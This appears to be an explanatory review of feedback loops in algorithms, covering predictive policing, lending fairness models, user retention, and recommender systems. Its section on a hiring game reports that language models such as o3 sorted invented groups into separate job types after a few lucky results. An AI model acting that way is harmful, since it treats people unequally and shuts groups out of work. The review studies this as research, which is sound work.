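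The main field evidence comes from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 boxes, each 500 by 500 feet, to patrol when they had time. A random draw determined whether the algorithm or a human analyst had chosen the boxes, and the officers didn't know which. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler later compared the arrests on 510 of those days in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*. Brantingham and Mohler had co-founded PredPol.

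The ethnic make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days, either across whole divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40). Total arrests in each division stayed level or fell slightly. Inside the boxes, arrests roughly doubled on algorithm days, but the algorithm had picked boxes with more crime. Arrests per recorded crime were about the same in two divisions and fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in the third, Foothill.

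Brantingham and colleagues argue that when the inputs are crimes the public reports, any feedback leads police towards places where people are asking for help. The urn model partly supports this argument, since the runaway feedback disappears when officers' own discoveries get no weight. But a non-significant difference does not prove equality, and 510 days of arrests could have been too little data to reveal a small gap.

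The comparison drew criticism. The Markup explained that the Los Angeles result amounts to a claim that the software was no worse than human analysts. Analysts who learned from the same history of policing may be a low standard. If the software and the analysts both sent officers disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods, the trial would find no difference between them.

The design also made a feedback loop nearly impossible to detect. Algorithm days and analyst days alternated at random within the same division, so a record that an algorithm patrol created on Monday was part of the history available to the analyst on Tuesday. If the software had started a loop, the effects would have spread to both kinds of day and largely cancelled out in the comparison. The trial provides decent evidence about who gets arrested on the day of a forecast but almost none about how years of forecasts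 affect the records, so it leaves the claims made from Oakland largely untested.

### Hiring from four invented groups

Language models can get into a similar loop within a single conversation, without any retraining, because the text they read before each decision includes their earlier decisions and the results. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, using a game psychologists had designed for people. The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2026.

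The model plays a consultant who fills 40 jobs in a fictional city. Each round has one vacancy and four applicants, one from each of four invented groups called Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. The model picks an applicant and is immediately told whether the hire succeeded. It is instructed to make as many successful hires as possible, but is not told that every applicant has a 90% chance of success at every job.

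The jobs fall into four types, such as doctors and teachers in one and janitors and cashiers in another. The main score measures how far each group ends up in its own type of job:

stratification = 2 − the average, over the four groups, of −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of a group's hires that went to each job type. The score is 0 if every group is spread evenly across the types and 2 if each group works in only one. Random hiring scores 0.25, because with about ten hires per group some unevenness arises by chance.

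People scored 0.84, and the most advanced models averaged 1.39. As a rough guide, a group scores 0.84 if about three quarters of its hires go to one job type and the rest are spread evenly, and 1.39 if about 90% go to one type. OpenAI's o3 scored 1.83. The lowest score among the advanced models was 0.89, from Qwen 2.5-72B when prompted to reason before answering.

Newer and larger models stratified more than their predecessors. Claude Sonnet 4's stratification score was more than eight times Claude 3 Haiku's when both answered directly. The published tests included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, according to Tech Brew's *AI has a big workplace bias problem*, which reports the same trend. Models that did better on BBQ, a standard bias test made up of separate questions, tended to do worse in the hiring game. A developer relying on BBQ alone would have picked the wrong models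 for making repeated decisions.

A model could produce much of this pattern simply by choosing the same group for a type of job until a hire fails. If each hire had a 90% chance of success, one group would fill all ten vacancies of that type 39% of the time, because only the first nine hires need to succeed. The model would be generalising from a few lucky results, much as the bank in the earlier example relied on its first impression.

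Wu and colleagues argue that the biases are new because the group that ended up in a given type of job usually changed from run to run. They also asked the models to fill single vacancies with no feedback, pooled 400 hires for each model, and found scores below the random baseline. This second check is weaker than it looks, because the 0.25 baseline applies to 40 hires, and 400 random hires spread evenly over the groups would score only about 0.02. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.23 when answering directly, so it may have had some leanings before the game began. With real ethnic labels and stereotyped jobs, the patterns were much more consistent across runs, which suggests that they came mostly from existing stereotypes.

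The biggest caveat is that the model could not have expected to do better by exploring than by sticking with one group. Every applicant had a 90% chance of success, so any way of filling the jobs would produce 36 successes on average. Keeping applicants out of a profession would harm them, but the instructions gave that harm no weight. The result therefore shows how unequally models may treat groups when nothing in the goal discourages it, but not that they give up good hires because of a prejudice.

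Most of the remedies that Wu and colleagues tried had limited effects:

- Asking for reasoning before the answer usually lowered the scores a little, and making the output more random did so significantly in only one of the four models tested.
- Cutting every applicant's chance of success to 10% lowered the scores more, presumably because frequent failures push a model to try someone else. With more realistic rates, between 6% and 87% depending on the job, GPT-4o still scored 0.82 when answering directly.
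- In a version about resettling refugees, adding each person's age and education lowered the average score by 0.70. Adding hair colour and the shape of a tattoo lowered it by 0.42.
- Instructions to be fair, or statements that the model or the city valued fairness or diversity, helped some models and not others.

A bonus for variety worked best. Each hire earned an extra 1/(1 + n) points, where n is the number of people from the same group the model had already hired for that type of job. Nearly all the models then scored below both random hiring and people playing for the same bonus, although Gemini remained biased. The size of the bonus helps explain this. Over 40 rounds, spreading hires evenly earns about 15 points more than giving each job type to a single group, compared with the 36 points expected from successful hires. The models responded to being rewarded for variety, but they may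 still have been drawing conclusions from small samples.

In another version, the groups did differ. Each was best at one type of job, with a 90% success rate, and had rates of 85%, 80% and 75% at the others. After 40 rounds, the two models tested named the best group for a job 26.3% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Extending the game to 80 rounds didn't help.

Wu and colleagues blame poor exploration, but the task is also very hard. In eighty rounds, an employer who explored evenly would try each group only five times in each type of job. If they then chose the group with the most successes, they would be right only about 39% of the time. When groups do differ, the variety bonus can also reduce the number of successful hires, because it penalises some correct choices. An employer deciding whether to use the bonus would need to know whether the groups differ, and a few dozen hires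 are too few to tell.

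## Decisions that change the people they are about

A bank could know every applicant's chance of repaying and still widen a gap between groups, because its loans change the people who receive them. A borrower who repays may return with a profitable business, while one who defaults returns with debts. More data would not prevent this, since the bank's predictions are already accurate.

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, built the standard model of this effect. Each person has a credit score x and a chance ρ(x) of repaying, and the bank lends to everyone above a cut-off. Repayment raises the score by c₊ points, default lowers it by c₋ points, and refusal leaves it alone. The expected change for a borrower is therefore

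Δ(x) = c₊·ρ(x) − c₋·(1 − ρ(x))

A group's mean score changes by the sum of Δ(x) over the people who get loans, divided by the size of the whole group. The paper sets c₊ at 75 and c₋ at 150, so a loan raises the borrower's score on average if their chance of repaying is above two thirds.

The bank has its own break-even point. If a default costs it four times what a repaid loan earns, it makes money on average only on borrowers with more than an 80% chance of repaying. When the bank's break-even point is higher than the borrowers', every loan it wants to make helps the borrower on average. Liu and colleagues (2018) prove that, under this condition, a bank seeking only profit never lowers a group's mean score.

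That guarantee can fail when the bank also has to meet a fairness rule. Demographic parity requires it to approve the same share of each group, while equal opportunity requires it to approve the same share of the people in each group who would repay. Schwöbel and Remmers (2022), in *The Long Arc of Fairness*, use hiring to explain the difference. If a larger share of male applicants than female applicants are qualified, equal opportunity lets an employer hire men at a higher rate, but demographic parity requires equal rates.

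### When more loans help and when they hurt

Suppose group A has five bands of equal size, with repayment chances of 90%, 70%, 50%, 40% and 30%. The bank first approves the people most likely to repay.

| Share of group A approved | Repayment chance in the last band added | Change in group A's mean score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | +10.5 |
| 40% | 70% | +12.0 |
| 60% | 50% | +4.5 |
| 80% | 40% | −7.5 |
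| 100% | 30% | −24.0 |

Suppose a bank breaks even on a loan when the borrower has an 80% chance of repaying. In group B, 80% of people have a 90% chance of repaying and the rest have a 50% chance, so the bank approves only the 80% with the higher chance.

Under demographic parity, the bank must approve both groups at the same rate, and the most profitable rate depends on the groups' relative sizes. If A makes up 30% of applicants, the bank approves 40% of each group, and A's mean rises by 12 points. If A makes up only 10%, the bank loses less on bad loans to A than it would by refusing good customers in B, so it approves 80% of each group, and A's mean falls by 7.5 points. Equal opportunity gives similar results here, with A's mean rising by 12 points in the first case and falling by 6.3 in the second.

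With no fairness rule, A gains 10.5 points and B gains 42, so both groups improve while the gap between them widens by 31.5 points. When demographic parity sets the rate at 40%, the gap widens by only 9 points, but mostly because B gets half as many loans as before.

Equal opportunity can also reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. If the profit-seeking bank already approves a larger share of the good borrowers in that group than in the other, the rule lowers the group's approval rate.

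Liu and colleagues (2018) ran the model on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, comparing white and Black borrowers. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the Black group's mean score, while equal opportunity and maximizing profit alone did not. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, none of the three policies lowered it, because the bank lent more cautiously to everyone.

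The scores and repayment rates in this experiment are real, but the 75-point gain and 150-point loss are assumptions, so the experiment shows only that demographic parity could do harm in a population like this one. The case for more lending would be stronger if being refused a loan also harmed applicants, or if the bank underestimated how likely the disadvantaged group was to repay and so started from too few loans. Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, found that a widely used American score misclassifies many borrowers, especially those with low scores, and that a more accurate model raised the standing of young, low-income and minority borrowers.

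### If acceptance always helps

In *Dynamic fairness*, Paaßen, Bunge and colleagues (2019) reached the opposite conclusion about demographic parity by modelling the effects of a decision differently. In their model, the people with the highest scores get a fixed number of places and always succeed, so the selection makes no errors. Each acceptance raises the future scores of that person's group, and nobody loses anything by being accepted. Scores also fall by a fixed fraction each round.

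In their example, 100 people in a protected group and 200 others compete for 50 places. If the protected group starts slightly behind, error-free selection eventually drives its mean score to zero, while the others' mean settles at 2.5. Under demographic parity, both means settle at about 1.7. Schwöbel and Remmers illustrate the intuition with a bank that lends only to the wealthy. The bank will be very accurate, because wealthy people can repay from other income, but people born poor never get the loan that might have changed their position.

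According to the example's equations, a small gap is multiplied each round by about 1.4 without demographic parity and 0.5 with it. The general formula for the multiplier without parity is 1 − α + α·ln(m/n), where α is the fraction of the score that decays each round, m is the number of people and n is the number of places. The multiplier exceeds 1, making the gap grow, only if fewer than about 37% of people get a place. If more do, a small gap closes without any fairness rule, so the vicious circle depends on scarcity as well as on feedback.

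### Deciding whether to qualify

People also respond to decisions they expect. Someone who thinks an employer will turn her down has less reason to pay for training, and without it she is unqualified, as the employer predicted. The economists Coate and Loury modelled this in 1993 to study affirmative action. *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (Liu, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) extends their model to algorithms that use many features and to groups whose features differ.

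In the model, becoming qualified costs a person C, which varies from person to person, and acceptance is worth w to anyone who gets it. The employer accepts qualified people at the true positive rate, TPR, and unqualified people at the false positive rate, FPR. Qualifying brings w·TPR − C on average and not qualifying brings w·FPR, so a person invests if

w·(TPR − FPR) > C

People's incentive to train depends on how well the employer distinguishes qualified from unqualified people, not on how many it hires. An employer that hires everyone gives people no more reason to train than one that hires nobody. After each round, the employer adjusts its hiring rule to the new share of qualified people. The process is in equilibrium when the rule and the share both stop changing.

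An imperfect hiring test can create two equilibria. Suppose a test passes 90% of qualified people and 20% of unqualified people, and a bad hire costs the employer as much as a good one earns. The employer then gains from hiring those who pass only if more than 18% of applicants are qualified. Suppose also that 10% of people qualify whatever happens, and 60% do if passing the test leads to a job. A group that starts with 10% qualified gets no jobs and stays at 10%, while a group that starts with 30% qualified gets hired and rises to 60%. The employer's beliefs about how many people in each group are qualified are accurate, even though the two groups may have the same abilities and face the same costs of qualifying.

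A perfect test would remove the bad equilibrium, because the employer would hire everyone who passed, even if few people did. Liu and colleagues (2019) prove that if a single decision rule makes no errors in any group, there is only one equilibrium in which anybody qualifies, and in it every group invests as much as the reward justifies.

The problem returns if the same score means different things in different groups. In an example from Microsoft Research, qualified students score above 1200 in one group and above 1500 in another, and a university admits everyone above 1400. It therefore rejects qualified students in the first group who score between 1200 and 1400, so fewer later students in that group make the effort to qualify. The university then finds it worthwhile to raise the cut-off to 1500, which discourages that group further.

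The paper solves a simplified version of this problem. Suppose qualified people score above 50 out of 100 in group A and above 70 in group B, with scores spread evenly on either side of those lines. The groups are of equal size, good and bad hires have equal stakes, and the reward is large enough that half of each group would become qualified if hiring were error-free. With a cut-off of 50, 50% of A and 36% of B become qualified, while with a cut-off of 70, 30% of A and 50% of B do. Whichever of these cut-offs the employer starts with remains its most profitable choice, so either can last indefinitely. At a cut-off of about 58, 42% of each group would become qualified, but even a slight disturbance would move the employer towards 50 or 70.

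In this example, both cut-offs can last only if the reward would lead between about 47% and 54% of people to qualify under an error-free rule. Outside that range, only one lasts, and it still favours one group. In another version of the model, where bad hires cost more than good ones earn, the employer's rule never settles and the disadvantage alternates between the groups.

Giving each group its own rule fixes the problem with the two cut-offs. The employer can use 50 for A and 70 for B, so that half of each group qualifies. With the imperfect test, however, separate rules can keep a group from improving. If the groups that start at 10% and 30% qualified are the same size, 20% of all applicants are qualified. Under a single rule, that is enough for the employer to use the test on everyone, and both groups rise to 60%. Separate rules would leave the group that started at 10% where it was.

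Subsidising the cost of qualifying is a safer remedy in this model because it always creates an equilibrium with more qualified people, although the population may not reach it. In simulations based on the same 2003 credit scores, very large subsidies for Black applicants sent the system into a cycle and lowered their average qualification rate, and large subsidies for one group reduced investment by others.

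This model also assumes that both groups expect the same reward. *Strategic Costs of Perceived Bias in Fair Selection* (2025) drops that assumption. In its model, a group that expects less from a job or a degree puts in less effort before selection.

### Copying the neighbours

Gaps can also last between groups that face the same rule and have equally informative scores. In *Unintended Selection*, Raab and Liu (2021) assume that the distribution of scores among qualified people is the same in every group, as is the distribution among unqualified people. If everyone weighed costs and benefits, as in the investment model, all groups would then qualify at the same rate. In Raab and Liu's model, people instead copy neighbours who seem to be doing well, and they see only members of their own group.

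If s is the share of a group that is qualified, the share in the next round is

s′ = s·W₁ / (s·W₁ + (1 − s)·W₀)

where W₁ and W₀ measure how well qualified and unqualified people are doing. Each round therefore multiplies the odds of being qualified, s/(1 − s), by W₁/W₀ in every group. Since the factor is the same for all groups, the ratio between their odds never changes.

For example, two equal-sized groups might start with 20% and 36% of their members qualified. If the overall average settles at 50%, they end up at 40% and 60%. The gap grows from 16 percentage points to 20 and then stays there. Throughout, the rule has the same false positive and false negative rates in both groups, so an audit of error rates would find nothing wrong.

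Raab and Liu simulated several remedies. Demographic parity left one group less qualified, because the institution met the requirement by accepting unqualified members, which weakened that group's reason to qualify. Separate cut-offs closed the gap, because each group independently settled at the same qualification rate. Loosening the rule slightly and temporarily for everybody had no lasting effect.

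The result depends on the groups being isolated from each other, which Raab and Liu call their most tenuous assumption. They conjecture that even weak contact between groups would remove the gap, and a simple calculation supports this. Once the average has settled, the gain is exactly 1, so any mixing pushes it below 1 and the gap shrinks. If 1% of each group copied the other group each round, the gap would halve in about 34 rounds.

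### When a fairer policy also pays the lender

On a fixed dataset, a lender that gives more weight to fairness accepts higher losses. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) ask whether this trade-off still holds after borrowers respond to the lender's policy. They find the policy that looks best on existing data for each of several weights on fairness, then compare these policies again on the populations they produce.

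Suppose a lender earns 1 when a loan is repaid and loses 4 when the borrower defaults. A loan to someone with an 80% chance of repaying earns nothing on average. But if that person repays and the chance rises to 90%, the next loan earns 0.5 on average. If the person defaults, the lender can refuse next time and lose nothing more. Approving this applicant is therefore worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 on average in the next round. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that a lender with costs like these gains from approving applicants slightly below its break-even point whenever repayment makes people more likely to repay again.

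The result also depends on the kind of fairness the lender aims for. If the aim is to help the worse-off group without cutting approvals for anyone, that condition is enough for some fairer policy to beat one that ignores fairness, in the sense that one side does better and neither does worse. If the aim is to equalise the groups, the lender may also refuse good customers in the better-off group, and its gains from the worse-off group have to outweigh that loss.

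In simulations with the 2003 credit scores, a default lowered a score by 150 points, a refusal lowered it by 50, and a repaid loan raised it by 37.5, 75 or 150. The lender minimised its immediate losses with a cut-off of about 655 for Black applicants. Lowering that cut-off to about 620, 580 or 550 for the three repayment gains respectively, with the white cut-off unchanged, reduced both the lender's later losses and the number of Black applicants refused. Under the equalising version, with a 75-point gain, the white cut-off rose from about 600 to 700, and the lender did best by ignoring fairness.

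This comparison leaves out the lender's losses before the population responds. Near the break-even point this hardly matters, but a loan with a 60% chance of repayment immediately loses 1 on average, twice what the lender later earns from a customer with a 90% chance. A lender that needs to survive the first round would have to include these early losses.

The paper also warns that the lender's gains can come from harm to borrowers if the lender judges its policy by accuracy and counts refusing someone who would have repaid as an error. Suppose an applicant has a 50% chance of repaying, and that repayment leaves this chance unchanged while default cuts it to 20%. If the lender refuses the loan, its chance of error next time is 50%. If it approves, the expected chance of error next time falls to 35%, because an applicant who has defaulted is easier to classify.

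Valdrighi and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation where scores could fall but never rise. As the lender approved more Black applicants, their average chance of repaying fell and the lender's measured accuracy improved. When the researchers counted only profits and losses on actual loans, the apparent gain disappeared.

### What would settle the disagreements

The lending models differ mainly in how a decision affects someone near the cut-off. Their assumptions about score changes imply very different points at which a loan leaves a person better off, on average, than a refusal.

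| Model | After repayment | After default | After refusal | A loan beats a refusal above a repayment chance of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (2018) | +75 | −150 | 0 | 67% |
| Valdrighi and colleagues | +37.5 | −150 | −50 | 53% |
| Valdrighi and colleagues | +75 | −150 | −50 | 44% |
| Valdrighi and colleagues | +150 | −150 | −50 | 33% |

In Paaßen and colleagues' model, acceptance is always better than rejection, so demographic parity can hardly fail. A lender could estimate how its decisions change applicants by following those just above and just below its cut-off. It would also need to know whether people who default become less likely to repay their next loan or only get a lower score. Valdrighi and colleagues treat a lower score as a real fall in the chance of repayment. If a default mostly lowers the score and not the chance of repayment, it does less damage to the person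 and is less useful for predicting future losses.

The investment models depend on how many more people qualify when the difference between the true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR) grows. Approval rates alone can't be used to measure this. An employer that picks half its applicants at random has the same approval rate as one that picks exactly the qualified half, but only the second gives people a reason to qualify. The employer's response matters too. Suppose a one-point rise in the share of qualified people leads the employer to use a rule that widens the difference between TPR and FPR by half a point. If each extra point of difference leads another 1.5% of people to qualify, the original rise produces a further rise of 0.75 points, a gain of 0.75, and a small disturbance dies out. If each extra point leads another 3% to qualify, the gain is 1.5 and the disturbance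 grows.

None of these papers measures that response. Liu and colleagues (2018), Liu and colleagues (2019) and Valdrighi and colleagues all use the same credit scores from 2003, which don't record how people reacted to a lender's rule. Because they share this data, their agreement is not independent confirmation. Liu and colleagues (2019) note that testing their model on a real application would require data from randomised trials. To test Raab and Liu's explanation, a trial would also have to record whom people learn from, since a group that copies only its own members could respond very differently from one that also sees outsiders succeed.

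## Retraining on the users and choices that remain

People can also respond to a system by leaving it, as non-native speakers may do when a voice assistant misunderstands them. Retraining on the users who stay can then make the assistant even worse for non-native speakers. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, described this loop with an equation for the size of each group of users:

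λₖ(t+1) = λₖ(t)·ν(Rₖ) + bₖ

Here λₖ(t) is the expected number of users from group k in round t, and Rₖ is the group's average error under the current model. The function ν gives the fraction of users who stay, which falls as the error rises, and bₖ is the number of newcomers from the group each round. After every round, the company retrains the model to minimise the average error over all remaining users.

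Suppose a group gains 200 users each round and keeps 80% of its existing ones. Its size settles at 1,000, where 200 people leave and 200 arrive. If retention falls to 75%, the group settles at 800. A five-point drop in retention therefore shrinks the group by a fifth, before retraining makes the service worse.

### When an equal start is unstable

The loop can start even if the model serves every group equally well. Equal sizes and equal errors can be a fixed point, but chance always disturbs the balance slightly, and the disturbance may grow. This depends on how much the retrained model favours a group that has gained a few users, and on how strongly people react to the change in errors. For k groups of equal size with equal errors, Hashimoto and colleagues prove that the balance is unstable if

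T > k·(1 − ν)/|ν′|

where T measures how far the model trades one group's error against another's when the mix of users changes, ν is the retention rate at the balance point, and |ν′| is how fast retention falls as errors rise.

In the simplest example, the model gives everyone the same number. One group wants −1, the other wants +1, and a user's error is the squared distance from what they want. When the groups are the same size, the best number is 0 and everyone's error is 1. The fraction of users who stay is e^(−R), where R is their error, so about 37% stay.

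Moving the number slightly towards +1 changes the two groups' errors at rates of −2 and +2. The squares of these rates add up to 8, and dividing by the curvature of the average error, which is 2, gives T = 4. The right-hand side is 2 × 0.632/0.368, or about 3.4. Since T is greater than this, the equal start is unstable.

If the +1 group has 51% of the users, the retrained model gives 0.02. That group then keeps 38.3% of its users and the other keeps 35.3%, so after the newcomers arrive its lead has grown from 2 percentage points to about 2.2. The gain, the factor by which the lead grows each round, is 3/e, or about 1.10. At that pace a 51–49 split becomes 55–45 in about 17 rounds. Eventually the model has almost no error for one group and an error near 4 for the other, which keeps fewer than 2% of its users each round.

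Loyal users can make this worse. If retention were e^(−0.5R), 61% of users at the balance point would stay and the gain would rise to 1.21. If it were e^(−1.5R), only 22% would stay and the gain would fall to 0.89, because most users in any round would be newcomers, who arrive in equal numbers from both groups.

The loop can also do damage when, unlike in this example, one model would suit everyone. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two groups of 1,000 users that a single dividing line could classify accurately. Random fluctuations gave one group slightly more users, and retraining moved the line to suit that group. In most runs, the model's accuracy for the other group fell sharply after about 300 rounds. In an example from *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (2024), retraining settles on a stable model that is 100% accurate for one group and 88% for the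 other.

All of this assumes that people leave when a model serves them badly. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (2024), an experiment with human participants, found that people, especially those in the disadvantaged group, may keep using an unfair model if they have a chance to improve their qualifications, so retention can hide a disparity. The paper warns that people may leave sooner where they can choose between competing services, and it leaves to future work how model updates and user reactions affect each other over time.

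### Training for the worst-off

A company that knew each user's group could give the groups equal weight in training, but many companies don't have this information and may not know which groups matter. Hashimoto and colleagues' remedy, distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), works without group labels. Ordinary training minimises the average error over current users. DRO considers every way of reweighting those users, up to a limit, and minimises the average error under the reweighting that makes it highest.

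Hashimoto and colleagues set the limit at (1/α − 1)², where α is the share of the smallest group the company wants to protect, using a standard measure of distance between distributions. This allows all the weight to go on any one group of at least that size, so no such group can have an average error above the worst case over the allowed reweightings. In practice, the company picks an error threshold, ignores everyone below it, and minimises the squared excess for everyone else.

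Suppose only 10% of users want +1 and the others want −1. Ordinary training predicts −0.8, with an error of 3.24 for the small group and 0.04 for the large one. DRO predicts 0, so everyone's error is 1. Both groups then keep the same fraction of their users, and if equal numbers of new users join each group, the difference between the groups' sizes shrinks by 63% each round.

In this example, however, DRO raises the average error from 0.36 to 1. It also leaves the company with fewer users in the long run, because ordinary training eventually satisfies one group so well that almost nobody in it leaves. A company that counted only its total users would have no reason to adopt DRO.

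Hashimoto and colleagues tested DRO on an autocomplete system. They trained simple language models on 366,361 tweets, using both training methods and five mixes of African American English and Standard American English. Online workers then retyped ten tweets in one of the two dialects with the system's help, rated the system, and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers used the 1,000 responses to simulate later rounds.

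In the simulation, DRO raised median satisfaction among users of African American English from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and retention from 70% to 85%. Both fell slightly among users of Standard American English. If those retention rates held, the minority group would end up twice as large as under ordinary training. But the workers were copying a dialect the researchers had assigned them, and they only said whether they would keep using the system. Nobody actually left or came back, so the experiment provides evidence about how service quality affects satisfaction, but much weaker evidence about the feedback loop.

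DRO also has trouble telling bad data from people the model serves badly, since both produce large errors. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (*DORO*, 2021) tried two versions of DRO on 5,049 records from a dataset for predicting reoffending. Both did worse than ordinary training, on average and for the worst-served demographic group, and their accuracy was unstable during training. When they removed the 1,000 cases that were hardest to predict, both versions became accurate and stable. When they then flipped a fifth of the remaining labels, the problem returned.

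Their solution is to set aside the small share of cases with the largest errors before applying DRO, which made DRO more accurate and stable. The company has to choose that share, and if it sets aside 5% of cases, it could discard most of a badly served group that makes up 3% of users. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) gave the first efficient method with a proven guarantee against both corrupted data and a changing population. The guarantee covers only models whose predictions depend on a weighted sum of features, which excludes neural networks.

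Hashimoto and colleagues advise against using DRO for loans, admissions or criminal justice, because the people with the largest errors may not belong to the groups that have historically faced discrimination. They also say the condition under which DRO protects a group over many rounds is hard to check in practice.

### How popularity feeds on itself

A similar loop can occur in a recommender system even if no users leave. The system predicts how likely each person is to choose each item and ranks the items accordingly. People mostly choose from the top of the list, and their choices become the data for the next round of training.

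Suppose two equally good cafés have 51 and 49 clicks, and an app lists the one with more clicks first. Of every 1,000 people who open the app, 300 click on whichever café is listed first and 100 on whichever is second. After the first 1,000 people, the totals are 351 and 149, so the leader's share has risen from 51% to 70%. It then levels off at 75%, because second place still brings in a quarter of the clicks. If the app showed only the leader, its share would approach 100%. To discover that the cafés are equally good, the company would have to swap their order for some people.

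Better predictions would not necessarily fix this. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* notes that even a perfectly accurate ranking can give very different amounts of attention to items with nearly equal scores. The loop can also be useful because it brings good items to more people. According to *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a review of 24 studies, the difficulty is telling whether an item became popular because of its quality or because the system promoted it.

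### Food venues in four cities

This loop works differently for restaurants than for songs and films because people have to travel to restaurants, restaurants can fill up, and each customer affects whom the others meet. *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes these features in a simulation of Boston, San Francisco, Detroit and Chicago.

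Weng and colleagues used phone location data from October 2016 to March 2017 to simulate 4,000 residents in each area, or 8,000 in Chicago, with equal numbers from four income bands based on the median income of each person's neighbourhood. The simulation repeated residents' real schedules for about three years, but on each food trip they went to one of up to 20 venues that the system recommended. The system considered only venues within a realistic distance that still had room, and it retrained every week on the previous four months of visits. To isolate the effect of retraining, the researchers ran the same simulation with systems trained only once.

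The table gives the results for Boston. Accuracy measures how well each algorithm predicted real visits that the researchers had held back. Segregation is 0 for someone who spends equal time around all four income bands and 1 for someone who meets only one band. A person whose exposure splits 40–20–20–20 scores 0.2, and the average in the real data was 0.291. The last two columns give the share of venues that no simulated resident visited for three months, averaged over the end of the run.

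| The algorithm ranks venues by | Accuracy | Segregation | Unvisited, retrained weekly | Unvisited, trained once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own past visits | 0.322 | 0.353 | 45.8% | 15.1% |
| Similarity to venues the person has visited | 0.308 | 0.283 | 21.0% | 5.1% |
| Visits by similar people | 0.271 | 0.225 | 61.8% | 19.3% |
| Where people in general go next | 0.066 | 0.182 | 47.1% | 12.0% |

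Across the four areas, between 21% and 71% of venues lost all their simulated visits when the system retrained, compared with 5% to 30% when it didn't. Retraining accounted for 55% to 75% of the loss under every algorithm. Venues in quiet neighbourhoods were much more likely to lose their visits, and those in lower-income neighbourhoods slightly more likely.

A venue that goes unvisited in the simulation may still be open, because the simulation leaves out most of its customers. The main runs also assume that residents follow the recommendations on every trip, so once a venue has gone four months without a simulated visit and dropped out of the training data, nobody can rediscover it by walking past. When Weng and colleagues let residents ignore some of the recommendations in Boston, fewer venues went unvisited. The percentages are therefore better evidence that retraining can leave venues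 unvisited than of how many it affects in real cities.

The most accurate algorithm left people 15% to 21% more segregated by income than they were in the real data. It sends people back to places they already go, which makes their visits easy to predict and keeps them among the same people. In Boston, retraining accounted for three quarters of the increase. The poorest quarter of people were already the most segregated, and their segregation score rose from 0.360 to 0.413.

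Retraining increased segregation under some algorithms but reduced it under the two that rely most on other people's visits, because they sent residents from different neighbourhoods to the same places. Those two also left many venues unvisited, so a city could become more mixed while losing more of its small restaurants. A company can avoid the worst results without giving up much accuracy. Switching from the most accurate algorithm to the second most accurate lowered the accuracy score by only 4% to 5% and reduced both segregation and the number of unvisited venues in all four areas.

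Weng and colleagues also tested a remedy that a company could add to its existing algorithm. It gives each venue a new score:

new score = (1 − w)·(original score) + w·(bonus for having few visitors)

The bonus is 1/log(2 + n), where n is the number of residents who visited in the past four months. The system rescales both parts to the same range. When w was set as high as possible without losing more than 15% of accuracy, the remedy cut the number of unvisited venues in Boston by 54% to 75%. Segregation fell by 4% to 14% under three algorithms and rose by 1% under the fourth. Under the most accurate algorithm, segregation fell from 21% above the real level to 13% above.

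A personalised alternative matched each person's list to their past share of less popular venues. It had little effect because most people had rarely visited such places. A company that judged the remedies only by how well they predicted past visits would reject the one that worked, because its benefits appear only after people act on the recommendations.

### When recommendations broaden choice

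Each person's choices can become more varied while different people's choices become more alike. If ten people each eat at a different café and then all switch to the same three famous ones, each person goes to three cafés instead of one, but the number of cafés with customers falls from ten to three. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) found this pattern in simulated online shopping.

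Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, argue that the individual benefit is partly an illusion. They simulated two years of Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening, retraining the recommender every month. At the end, people who relied more on recommendations generally spread their consumption more evenly than those who relied on them less. But individual variety fell during each simulation, however often people followed the recommendations.

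Barlacchi and colleagues blame the feedback loop, but the decline also occurred when nobody followed recommendations, so it must have at least one other cause. A likely one is the rule for unaided choices, which draws 80% of a person's options from items already popular with that person or with everyone. The results for the whole market are more convincing because they changed with the use of recommendations. These results use the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all items sell equally and near 1 when a few account for nearly all sales. Under one algorithm, the coefficient for Amazon purchases rose from 0.71 with no use of recommendations to 0.95 with full use. The changes on Last.fm were small, and the growth in concentration slowed over time on both platforms.

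The best experimental evidence suggests the opposite. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports a 60-day trial with 8.5 million Netflix subscribers in early 2025. A random group kept the old version of the recommender while the others received each improvement as Netflix released it. The improvements moved viewing from the most popular 5% of titles to moderately popular ones, and an index of concentration (the sum of the squared shares of all titles) fell by 1.2%. The less popular half of the catalogue gained almost nothing. Viewing probably shifted because a weak recommender falls back on hits when it has too little data about a title, and a better one needs less data to match a title to its audience.

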